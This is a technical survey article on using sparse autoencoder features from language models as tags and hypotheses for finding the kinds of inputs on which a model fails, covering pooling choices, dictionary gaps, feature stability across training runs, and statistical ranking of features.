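# Sparse autoencoder features as hypotheses about which inputs make a language model fail

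## Failing inputs, sparse autoencoders and the idea that joins them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a language model into thousands of separate signals, called features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as country names, court citations or questions put to the reader. Early SAEs worked directly on images, and researchers later applied the method to the internal activity of language models. More recently, some researchers have used the same features to study collections of text, recording which features are active on each document. One use is to find the kinds of input that make a model fail. If a feature is active on many of the prompts that a model gets wrong and on few of those it gets right, then whatever the feature responds to is a testable candidate explanation for the failures.

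### What an average score hides

Suppose a company tests a model on five thousand questions that customers typed in their own words, and the model gets 600 of them wrong. An automatic test, a person who reads the answers, or another language model acting as a judge gives each question a failure label, which can be a pass or fail or a score between 0 and 1. The average, 88% correct, doesn't show what to fix. The 600 questions may be scattered at random, or most of them may contain two requests at once, a date in the American order, or something that no one at the company has thought of.

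Averages do hide large differences. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, cite an analysis of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, in which an overall score of 54% covered topic scores from 27% to 74%. A starker case comes from *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), which examines a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and technology. The model was right on 93% of 7,600 test articles and made 475 errors. Nine groups of similar articles, 452 in all, had a joint accuracy of only 3%, so they held more than nine tenths of the errors. (The search kept only groups with at most 10% accuracy, so the low figure is partly by design. That so few groups hold so many of the errors is still informative.)

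An analyst with a spreadsheet of loan applications could sort a model's errors by income or age. Text has no such columns, and Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) point out in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that single words or pieces of words are often too fine-grained to replace them. Some benchmarks come with topic labels, but these are coarse, and people have to write most of them by hand. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) starts from a similar complaint, that standard benchmarks report one aggregate accuracy when practitioners need to know which capabilities a model lacks.

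### What a useful hypothesis looks like

In this setting, a hypothesis is a testable statement in words that the model fails more often on inputs with a given property. For example, one of the nine groups from the news classifier contained 45 business articles, all of which the model misclassified as world news. Many of them named a country, which suggests the hypothesis that the model fails more often on business articles that name a country than on those that don't. One can test this by marking which articles name a country in a set of business articles that played no part in the search, then comparing the two failure rates. A better test is to remove the country from an article and run the model again.

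By contrast, the hypothesis "the model fails on articles whose topic is hard to make out" is nearly circular, though it sounds like an explanation and may correlate well with the failures. No one could apply it to a new article without first guessing how the model would do.

Restatements like these are a practical problem because they can score well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods for finding what in a restaurant review predicts its star rating. On this one dataset, a method that relied on a language model's own suggestions predicted ratings slightly better overall than the paper's SAE method. But its most predictive suggestions were phrases such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which only restates the rating. The SAE method found mentions of food poisoning, aggressive staff and dishonest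 business practices, which a restaurant owner could act on.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human raters whether they could apply a hypothesis to new examples easily and without ambiguity, and whether they would want to explore it further. The news example meets both criteria. But these criteria are only a first filter, because Yan and colleagues also found that features people liked did not always help them in an actual task.

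A hypothesis can also correctly identify inputs with a high error rate when the labels, rather than the model, are wrong. In another of the nine groups, the classifier was right on 3% of 139 articles. On inspection, these articles were about businesses and their technology, and their reference labels seemed to be wrong. When five doctoral students tried Kerrigan and colleagues' tool on the same news collection, some found features with high error rates but could not tell from the short snippets on display whether the model or the label was wrong.

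### From activations to features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns every token into a list of numbers, the activations, which carry what the model has computed about the token in its context. In the news classifier that Kerrigan and colleagues studied, the list has 768 entries per token. Most entries, or "neurons", do not stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

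The leading explanation for this is called superposition. A model has to track far more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept its own direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons, and the directions overlap a little. The overlap does little harm because any given stretch of text involves only a few concepts. Bricken and colleagues give a second reason, using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's next word perfectly and has to guess among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.7. Training a language model to predict text can therefore produce mixed neurons even without superposition.

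An SAE tries to undo the mixing after the fact. It has two layers. The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ of one token into a much longer vector $a$, with one entry per feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $a$:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either off (0) or on to some positive degree. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature, and the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ come out of training, which lowers this loss, averaged over a great many tokens:

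$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty the task would be trivial, because a vector with more entries than $x$ could hold a copy of $x$. The penalty forces the network to describe each token with few features, and features that each account for much of a token's description tend to be the ones people can recognise. However, the network could lower the penalty without using fewer features by making every activation tiny and every direction long. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each $a_i$ in the penalty by the length of its direction.

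A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $a$ for each token, setting the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI chose this design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) because it sets the degree of sparsity directly. It also avoids the penalty's side effect of pushing all activations below their true values.

SAEs vary widely in size. Kerrigan and colleagues expanded their 768 numbers into 6,144 features, with 8 active per token. Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

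A toy dictionary of five features illustrates the output. The numbers and the two business news sentences are invented.

| Feature responds to | "The carmaker's profits in Brazil fell last quarter." | "Shares in the software maker rose after strong earnings." |
|---|---|---|
| names of countries | 4.1 | 0 |
| company finances | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| sports results | 0 | 0 |
| software and computing | 0 | 2.2 |
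| questions put to the reader | 0 | 0 |

For the token "Brazil", the SAE might reconstruct the activations as the constant plus 4.1 times the country direction plus 0.7 times the finance direction. Each figure in the table is the feature's highest value on any token in the sentence, which is one way to pool the token values into a single number per text.

Real dictionaries are less neat. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe the first five features of one of their dictionaries. The descriptions included last names, words that begin with "w" and "actions performed by a subject or object". The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted the feature's activity on other text, where 1 is perfect. The best of the five scored 0.57 and the worst scored below zero.

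### Features as tags for failing inputs

An SAE is trained without failure labels. Its dictionary can then tag any collection of prompts, with each active feature as one tag. For each feature, an analyst compares how often the model fails on prompts where the feature is active with how often it fails on the rest. The features with the largest gaps, put into words, become the hypotheses. In the toy example, suppose the classifier wrongly files the first sentence under world news and gets the second one right. The finance feature is active on both, so it can't distinguish the failure from the success. The country feature is active only on the failure, but the absence of software talk fits the failure equally well, so the method needs hundreds or thousands of labelled prompts to separate such explanations. With thousands of features to choose from, a few will also line up with the failures by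 luck, so a hypothesis should be tested on held-out data, meaning prompts that were not used in the search.

SAEs have a mixed record on other tasks, which raises doubts about using them here. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) review two large evaluations with discouraging results. In one, on 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's raw activations. In the other, several simple methods, including just asking a language model, beat SAEs at detecting a given concept. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the activations an SAE rebuilds hold less information than the originals. But they argue that in all these tasks somebody names the concept beforehand. An analyst with 600 unexplained failures has no concept to name, and needs a long list of candidates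 to search through.

This argument seems right, and it closely fits the problem of finding inputs that make a model fail. It explains why the negative results need not carry over to that problem. Showing that SAEs find better candidates than other methods would still require comparing them directly.

The tags don't need to reveal how the failing model works, either. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, separate the claim that a feature's description predicts when the feature is active from the much stronger claim that the model uses the feature in its computation. The weaker claim is enough for tagging. The activations can even come from a different model, a "reader", which processes the prompts only to produce activations for the SAE.

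The more serious limit is the dictionary. If no feature tracks the property that causes the failures, the search cannot return it, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. An inactive feature also does not prove that a property is absent. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a defect called absorption, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a "countries" feature might not activate on Brazil because a "Brazil" feature activates instead.

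### Two rival ways to describe failures

The older alternative uses dense embeddings, numerical vectors in which similar texts lie close together. An analyst clusters the vectors, looks for clusters with many failures, and tries to say what their members have in common. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that single dimensions of such a vector are as hard to interpret as single neurons, and for the same reason: each concept is spread over many dimensions, and each dimension is involved in many concepts. The analyst therefore has to work out what a cluster means from its examples.

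Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, tested this approach on 1,235 settings in which the right answer was known. Domino found the failing group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35% of settings. The data were images and time series, so the results are little evidence about text, though they do suggest that the problem is hard. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites a finding that models which do badly on a discovered cluster often do not do badly on the full set of inputs that fit the cluster's description. For example, a cluster described as business articles about Brazil may contain the ones that the model got wrong and leave out all the ones that it got right.

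The other rival method is to show a language model some failing and some passing inputs and ask what distinguishes them. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), GPT-3 proposes differences from a small sample of each group, and a second model then checks each proposal on a larger sample. This has the advantage that the output is already in words. But a model can take in only a limited number of examples at a time, and Movva and colleagues note that checking every proposal against every text takes one model call per pair. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues present SAE features as cheaper than having a language model annotate everything and easier to steer towards a chosen property than dense embeddings.

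### A short history

Readable sparse vectors for sentences date back to at least 2018. The current line of work began in 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues showed that SAEs could extract readable features from small language models. Bricken and colleagues showed the same a few weeks later, splitting a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in their main analysis. In 2024, companies applied the method to commercial models. Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4.

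The same year, O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on text embeddings of some 425,000 paper abstracts in astrophysics and machine learning, instead of on language model activations. Each feature therefore described a whole abstract rather than one token. A related workshop paper, *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, reports higher interpretability scores for such features than for features from language model activations.

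In 2025, Movva and colleagues used features to generate hypotheses by matching the features of documents to an outcome such as clicks or star ratings. By the end of that year, Jiang and colleagues were using features to compare datasets, and Bohacek and colleagues were using them to break down benchmark scores by concept. In 2026, Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool that ranks features by how often a text classifier errs on the articles that activate them.

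## Turning a text into a vector of features

To compare failing prompts with passing ones, an analyst needs a table with one row per prompt and one column per feature. An SAE that works on token activations gives one list of feature activations per token, so the analyst has to reduce the 300 lists from a 300-token prompt to a single list, the prompt's feature vector. The SAE, the reduction method and the model that processes the text all affect which causes of failure the search can find.

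### Two designs

Jiang and colleagues pass each document through a reader model, Llama 3.3 70B (an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters), and record every token's activations at layer 50. A pretrained SAE from the company Goodfire turns each token's activations into 65,536 features. As in the toy table, they keep each feature's highest value on any token (max-pooling). To use the features as tags, they convert each value to a yes or a no. The reader model processes each document once, and the analyst can store the feature vectors for later comparisons.

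Movva and colleagues instead train a small SAE on the dataset under study. They start from a dense embedding of each text, a list of 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI embedding model computes for the text as a whole. Their SAE encodes this embedding $e$ as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(e - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})\big)$$

where TopK is the step that keeps only the $k$ largest entries. The embedding already covers the whole text, so $z$ is the feature vector and there is nothing left to pool.

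| | Large pretrained SAE | Small SAE on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| What the SAE encodes | activations of each token | one embedding per text |
| Training data | a million chat conversations | the texts under study |
| Number of features | 65,536 | about 1,000 |
| Who pools | the analyst, after the SAE | the embedding model, before the SAE |
| Feature names | 61,521 ready-made | written only for the features that predict the outcome |
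| Main cost | running a very large model over every text | a few minutes of training on one graphics processor |

Movva and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure with the small design, including naming the selected features, costs about $1 and takes about 20 minutes for 200,000 restaurant reviews. The dictionary can be small because it only has to cover one domain, not all of language. The small size also reduces the risk of chance matches, since with 5,000 labelled prompts it gives one column for every five prompts, while the large dictionary has about thirteen columns for every prompt.

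The large dictionary covers far more, including types of code, foreign languages and habits of phrasing that few people would think to look for, but it works best on text like its training data. When Jiang and colleagues used it to search for documents with a given property, it did better on chat responses, reasoning traces and general text than on specialised material. On a set of insurance questions, it may have only a few insurance features, which are active on nearly every prompt, while an SAE trained on those questions could separate claims from cancellations.

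The small SAE can only find what the embedding preserves. *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, a 2026 paper on embeddings of long texts, argues that averaging over sentences with different subjects produces a diluted mix of them. One odd clause in a long prompt may therefore have little effect on the embedding. The SAE also allows only $k$ features per text, so a prompt that touches on more than $k$ subjects will lose some of them.

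### How length distorts the pooled value

Suppose the feature for country names has the activation $a_t$ on token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens. There are four common ways to get one number for the text:

- the maximum, $\max_t a_t$
- the mean, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t$
- the sum, $\sum_t a_t$
- presence, which is 1 if any $a_t$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

We treat the toy example's sentence about the carmaker's profits in Brazil as 10 tokens long. The feature has the value 4.1 on "Brazil" and 0 on the other tokens. We compare this sentence with two invented articles of 400 tokens each. The first names Brazil once, again with a value of 4.1. The second names no country, but the feature is weakly active, at 0.3, on twenty tokens such as "overseas" and "exports".

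| Pooling | Sentence, names Brazil | Long article, names Brazil once | Long article, names no country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.41 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Sum | 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Presence (threshold 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Presence (threshold 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mean shrinks with length, so the article that names Brazil scores a fortieth as much as the sentence, and less than the article that names no country. The sum grows with length, because a long text collects many weak activations that together outweigh one clear mention. Presence with a threshold of zero is the same for all three texts, but a higher threshold fixes this.

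The maximum gets all three right here, but it also depends on length, because a feature has more chances to be active in a long text. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in SAEs trained on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, features that reappeared in nearly every training run were active on 0.44% of tokens on average. If those tokens were spread at random, such a feature would be active in about 4% of 10-token texts and 83% of 400-token texts. The true difference is smaller because activations cluster (a text that names Brazil once will often name it again), but long texts will still get more tags than short ones.

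If long prompts fail more often, as they may well do, most features will look more common among the failures simply because long prompts contain more of everything. Comparing prompts of similar length removes much of this effect. Jiang and colleagues also count a document as having a feature only if more than one of its tokens activates the feature. This filters out some stray activations, but it would miss the feature in the Brazil sentence.

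The few direct comparisons of pooling methods disagree. *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses SAE features for document search, reports that the sum was slightly but consistently better than the maximum, probably because repeated weak activations are evidence of what a document is about. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which pools raw activations rather than SAE features, the maximum was best for detecting social and governance content, and the last token's activation was best for environmental content.

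Neither work covers failing inputs, and Jiang and colleagues say the choice of pooling method needs better benchmarks. For failures that a single word or symbol might trigger, the maximum or a thresholded presence seems the better default. The mean is better for qualities that run through a whole text, such as its tone.

### Speakers, windows and chunks

A transcript usually contains instructions, a user's request and the model's answer. To find inputs that cause failure, the analyst should pool feature activations only over the input's tokens. Otherwise the top features may well describe traits of the failed answers, such as apologies and abandoned calculations. These features separate failures from successes very well but don't identify a cause.

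In models such as Llama, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The user's tokens therefore get the same activations whether or not an answer follows, so one pass over the transcript can produce a separate vector for each speaker. However, activations on the answer also carry information about the request.

Separate vectors for prompts and responses can reveal links between the two. Jiang and colleagues made them for 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open language model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts tended to occur with features for hope in the responses, because many of the mathematics answers contained the words "I hope it is correct".

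It is also safer to mask start-of-text tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, removed these tokens from their SAEs' training data, along with activations more than ten times the usual size. An SAE trained this way may give arbitrary values on the excluded tokens, and with max-pooling a single arbitrary value can determine a feature's entry for the whole text.

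Goodfire's service accepted at most 2,048 tokens, so Jiang and colleagues analysed only documents within that limit. An analyst can cut longer documents into overlapping windows, encode each window and take each feature's maximum over all of them. The windows overlap so that a phrase split at the end of one appears whole in the next. Summing instead of taking the maximum would count the overlapping tokens twice. Tokens near the start of a window lose their earlier context, so a pronoun may refer to something outside the window.

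Ghosh and colleagues trained their SAEs on stretches of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, depending on the model. Windows of about the training length keep the activations close to what the SAE has learned to encode. Treating each window as a row is risky, because a failing transcript of twenty windows would add twenty rows labelled as failures, most of them unrelated to the failure. I would make one row per transcript and record which window gave the maximum.

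Some properties of a text don't show on any single token, and pooling after the SAE is unlikely to recover them. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the example of backtracking, where a text drops one plan and tries another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" backtracks without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" has the word but doesn't backtrack. They therefore averaged activations from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained SAEs on the averages. They compared these with token-level SAEs that had the same number of features and were trained on the same billion tokens of text.

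In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% of the chunk-level ones represented a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain, compared with 17.2% of the token-level ones. After the researchers removed the cue words, chunk-level features still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while token-level features detected under 5%. Another version, which learns to predict the neighbouring chunk instead of reconstructing its own, was best at matching passages from the same document that shared little wording.

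These gains are large, but the chunk-level SAE can miss details. It has about 128 active features per chunk, while the token-level SAE has about 128 per token. One mention of Brazil in 512 tokens makes up about a five-hundredth of the average and may not show up in the features at all. Chunk-level features are therefore better suited to failures that depend on a passage's argument or style, and token-level features to failures that depend on a detail. The small SAE on embeddings has the same weakness as the chunk-level one.

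### Reading with the failing model or with another

Kerrigan and colleagues took activations from the news classifier that made the errors. Jiang and colleagues ran text from Grok-4, GPT-5 and other models through Llama. Either approach is legitimate, since the features only have to predict failures.

A separate reader has practical advantages. Outsiders can't get the activations of most commercial models. Good SAEs with named features exist for only some open models, and training a large one is expensive. Using one reader also gives every model under study the same columns, so an analyst can check whether two models fail on the same kinds of input. Finally, a weak model's own features may be poor. If it fails on questions containing slang it never learned, it may have no feature for that slang, while a stronger reader does.

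The reason to use the failing model's own activations is that they reflect how that model interpreted the input. Suppose it confuses two drugs with similar names. Its feature for the first drug might be active on prompts about the second, and failures on those prompts would correlate with that feature. A model that reads the text better and distinguishes the two drugs could still flag prompts about the second, but its features wouldn't reveal the confusion.

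Another risk is that a model's activations may include something like its own uncertainty. A feature for that could separate failures from successes very well while revealing nothing about the inputs except that they are hard for the model.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) aims to find fine-grained differences in performance between language models. It trains its SAE on vectors that combine a word's embedding in context with the probabilities the models assign to it, so the features can pick out contexts that are similar both in meaning and in how well the models predict them. This method needs the models' probabilities but not their activations, though many commercial services don't provide full probabilities either.

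A strong, separate reader model seems the sensible default for producing a first list of hypotheses. If its features explain little about the failures and the failing model has open weights, that model's own activations are worth trying.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Some features may be missing from a dictionary because its publisher removed them. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for 61,521 of Goodfire's 65,536 features. They suggest that the other 4,015, about 6%, may be missing because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features". If a model gives bad answers to requests about weapons or self-harm, the most useful features for studying those failures may be among the ones removed. Neighbouring features, such as those for chemistry or distress, may still activate on some of these prompts. An analyst can check by running a few dozen relevant prompts through the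 SAE and seeing whether any named feature separates them from ordinary ones. In the small design the analyst trains the SAE, so no publisher has removed anything, but the SAE may still lack a feature for the concept.

Other concepts are missing because the SAE never learned them. Training rewards good reconstruction on average, so common properties get features first and rare ones may get none. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an extreme case using artificial data with 128 known features. One method, which sets targets for how often its features activate, recovered all of them when the targets covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9% when they did not. Real text is different, but a property that affects one prompt in five hundred could easily be missed in the same way. Lamsiyah and colleagues also note that when a search finds no feature for a concept, the model's activations may lack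 the distinction, or the cause may be the SAE's design, training data or encoder.

A larger dictionary can also split one broad feature from a smaller dictionary into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Suppose that 200 prompts contain a date and the model fails on 40% of them. With one date feature, the standard error of that failure rate is about 3.5 percentage points. If the dictionary instead has eight features for eight date formats, with 25 prompts each, the standard error for each is about 10 points. The effect is then much harder to distinguish from chance, even though the prompts are the same.

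Absorption, where a specialised feature is active in place of the general one, is worse because it changes the failure rates. Suppose that 100 articles name a country and the model gets 40 of them wrong. Thirty of the 100 are about Brazil, and the model gets 20 of those wrong. If a Brazil feature absorbs them, the country feature is left with 70 articles and 20 errors, a failure rate of 29% instead of 40%. The 30 Brazil articles also move into the group "without a country" and raise its failure rate. Both changes shrink the difference in failure rates that the analyst is looking for.

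More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a tenth of the usual data or less often had less absorption than those trained on all of it. One remedy is to group features with related names and treat a text as tagged if any of them is active, but the names are often unreliable. Another is to use a much larger dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found that SAEs with 65,000 or 131,000 features best recovered every level of three sets of nested categories (word beginnings, places and species). In some cases a general feature disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further.

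### Whether a second training run gives the same features

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers (or "seeds") lead to different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of another, choosing the pairs that maximized total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

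On Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between two runs. In nine runs on a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features were still readable. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The closest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. An analyst who had only the other run's features might have missed a failure involving court citations.

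Research from 2026 gives a more detailed and somewhat more hopeful picture. The measures below differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Study | SAE | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | shared between two runs | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,000 features | shared between two runs | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | average chance that a feature reappears in another run | about 75% |
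| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, a tenth of the usual training data | shared with an SAE trained on all of it | 29% |

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8%. Their test was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions. Stability also depended heavily on the SAE type. With the older design, which uses a sparsity penalty, 81% of the features were stable and 0.3% unstable, but the reconstruction explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

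Even the unstable features aren't pure noise, because together they span much the same region of activation space in every run, though each run divides that region differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly concludes that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds, but frequent and clear ones tend to be stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that tying each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction during training makes separate runs more alike.

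Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that there is a fixed stock of basic features and that an SAE learns the most common ones first. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents a single word for the pair, "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person then needs both "sidewalktree" and a second word for "no sidewalk". Having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" is more efficient, and an SAE trained to use few features should learn separate features for the same reason. In support, about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

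This is encouraging for the small design, which also works on text embeddings and has about a thousand features. However, it is trained on one dataset, which may hold only a few thousand texts, and the amount of training data affects which features an SAE learns. When Ghosh and colleagues trained an SAE on 5 million tokens instead of 500 million, only 2% of its features strictly matched those of the full version. With 25 million tokens, 17% did. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the features are reproducible.

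Unstable features are less of a problem for finding failures than for making claims about how a model works. A hypothesis that passes a test on held-out data is useful even if a second SAE would not have led to it. However, failing to find a pattern with one SAE is weak evidence that none exists.

With the small design, an analyst can train several SAEs from different seeds and merge their lists of candidates for a few dollars. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly pooled the features of many token-level SAE runs, dropped the duplicates and built a new SAE from the most reproducible features, with almost no loss in reconstruction. But selecting for stability can remove features that would help find failures. The unstable features were rarer, and their descriptions mentioned a substring (a fragment of a word) 39% of the time, against 11% for the stable ones. If a model fails on an odd spelling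 or a stray symbol, the feature that would reveal it may appear in only some runs.

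## Ranking features by how well they separate failing from passing inputs

Once every prompt has a feature vector and a failure label, an analyst can score each feature by how differently it activates on failing and passing prompts. Suppose a model fails on 1,000 of 10,000 prompts. Feature A is active on 400 prompts, and the model fails on 120 of them. Feature B is active on only 5 prompts, and the model fails on all 5. The common scores rank these two features in different orders.

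### Three scores

The frequency difference is the share of failing prompts on which a feature is active, minus the same share among passing prompts. Jiang and colleagues use it to compare datasets, and the failing and passing prompts can be the two datasets. Feature A is active on 120 of 1,000 failing prompts (12.0%) and 280 of 9,000 passing ones (3.1%), so its frequency difference is 8.9 percentage points.

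A feature's separation score is the failure rate among prompts that have the feature minus the failure rate among prompts that don't.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the feature | 400 | 5 |
| Failures among them | 120 | 5 |
| Failures expected if the feature were irrelevant | 40 | 0.5 |
| Frequency difference | 8.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Separation score | 20.8 points | 90.0 points |

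Both scores rest on the surplus $e$, the number of failures beyond what chance would give, which is 80 for A and 4.5 for B. If $N$ is the number of prompts, $p$ the overall failure rate and $q$ the share of prompts with the feature, then

$$\text{frequency difference} = \frac{e}{N\,p(1-p)}, \qquad \text{separation score} = \frac{e}{N\,q(1-q)}$$

The frequency difference has the same denominator for every feature, so it ranks features by how many surplus failures they cover. The separation score's denominator shrinks as a feature gets rarer, so a rare feature can reach the top with very few surplus failures. The separation score better measures how risky a prompt with the property is, and the frequency difference better indicates what share of the failures the property might account for.

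Both scores treat features one at a time, so ten overlapping features for dates could take ten places in the ranking. A logistic regression on all features at once removes some of this duplication. It predicts the probability of failure from a weighted sum of the prompt's features, with an L1 penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\Big(y_i,\; \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\big)\Big) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

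Here $y_i$ is the failure label of prompt $i$, $z_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ on that prompt, $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and $\ell$ is the prediction loss. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. A feature gets a nonzero weight only if its covariance with the errors of the current prediction is larger than $\lambda$.

At the start, the regression predicts a 10% risk for every prompt. For features that are either on or off, the covariance is then the surplus divided by $N$, which is 0.008 for A and 0.00045 for B. As the analyst lowers $\lambda$, A therefore enters at a penalty about 18 times as high as B does, and the first feature to enter is the one with the largest frequency difference. After that, the other features enter based on how well they predict the failures that A does not yet predict, so a near-copy of A adds little. When two features overlap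 heavily, chance variation in the data can determine which one the regression keeps, so a zero weight is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

### Rare features

Feature B's score of 90 points is weaker evidence than it looks. If B had nothing to do with the failures, the chance of five failures out of five would be $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000, but a large dictionary has many rare features. Suppose 10,000 features unrelated to the failures are each active on exactly five prompts. By chance, about 86 of them will have at least three failures among their five prompts. Those 86 will have separation scores of 50 points or more and rank above A, even though A's link to the failures is beyond reasonable doubt.

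A minimum count removes most of this noise. Jiang and colleagues keep at most 200 features, and only those whose frequency difference exceeds 3 percentage points. With 1,000 failures, a feature must be active on more than 30 failing prompts.

The drawback is that a real but narrow cause of failure disappears too. For example, B might respond to a stray control character that reliably garbles the model's input. Five prompts are too few to tell, but the analyst can write fifty new prompts that contain the character and run the model on them, which usually takes less work than debating the statistics.

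### Testing 65,536 features at once

A test at the usual 5% level flags a feature when chance alone would produce a gap that large at most 5% of the time. If none of 65,536 features were related to the failures, the test would still flag about 3,300 of them (65,536 × 0.05).

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0000008. Feature A passes easily because its surplus of 80 failures is more than 13 standard deviations from zero. Feature B does not pass, and no feature active on fewer than seven prompts could, even if the model failed on all of them.

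Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. An analyst who plans to check the list by hand can tolerate a few, and may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms in the list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this for SAE features with "knockoffs", which are decoy columns. Each decoy imitates a real feature's correlations with the other features but is generated without the labels. An L1-regularised regression is then fitted to the real features and decoys together. Each real feature's score is its absolute weight minus its decoy's, and the cut-off depends on how often the decoy's is larger.

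Enkhbayar tried this on 4,096 film-review sentences with positive or negative labels, using 512 features from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. At a target rate of 10%, the method kept 129 features, and one would expect at most about 13 of them to be false.

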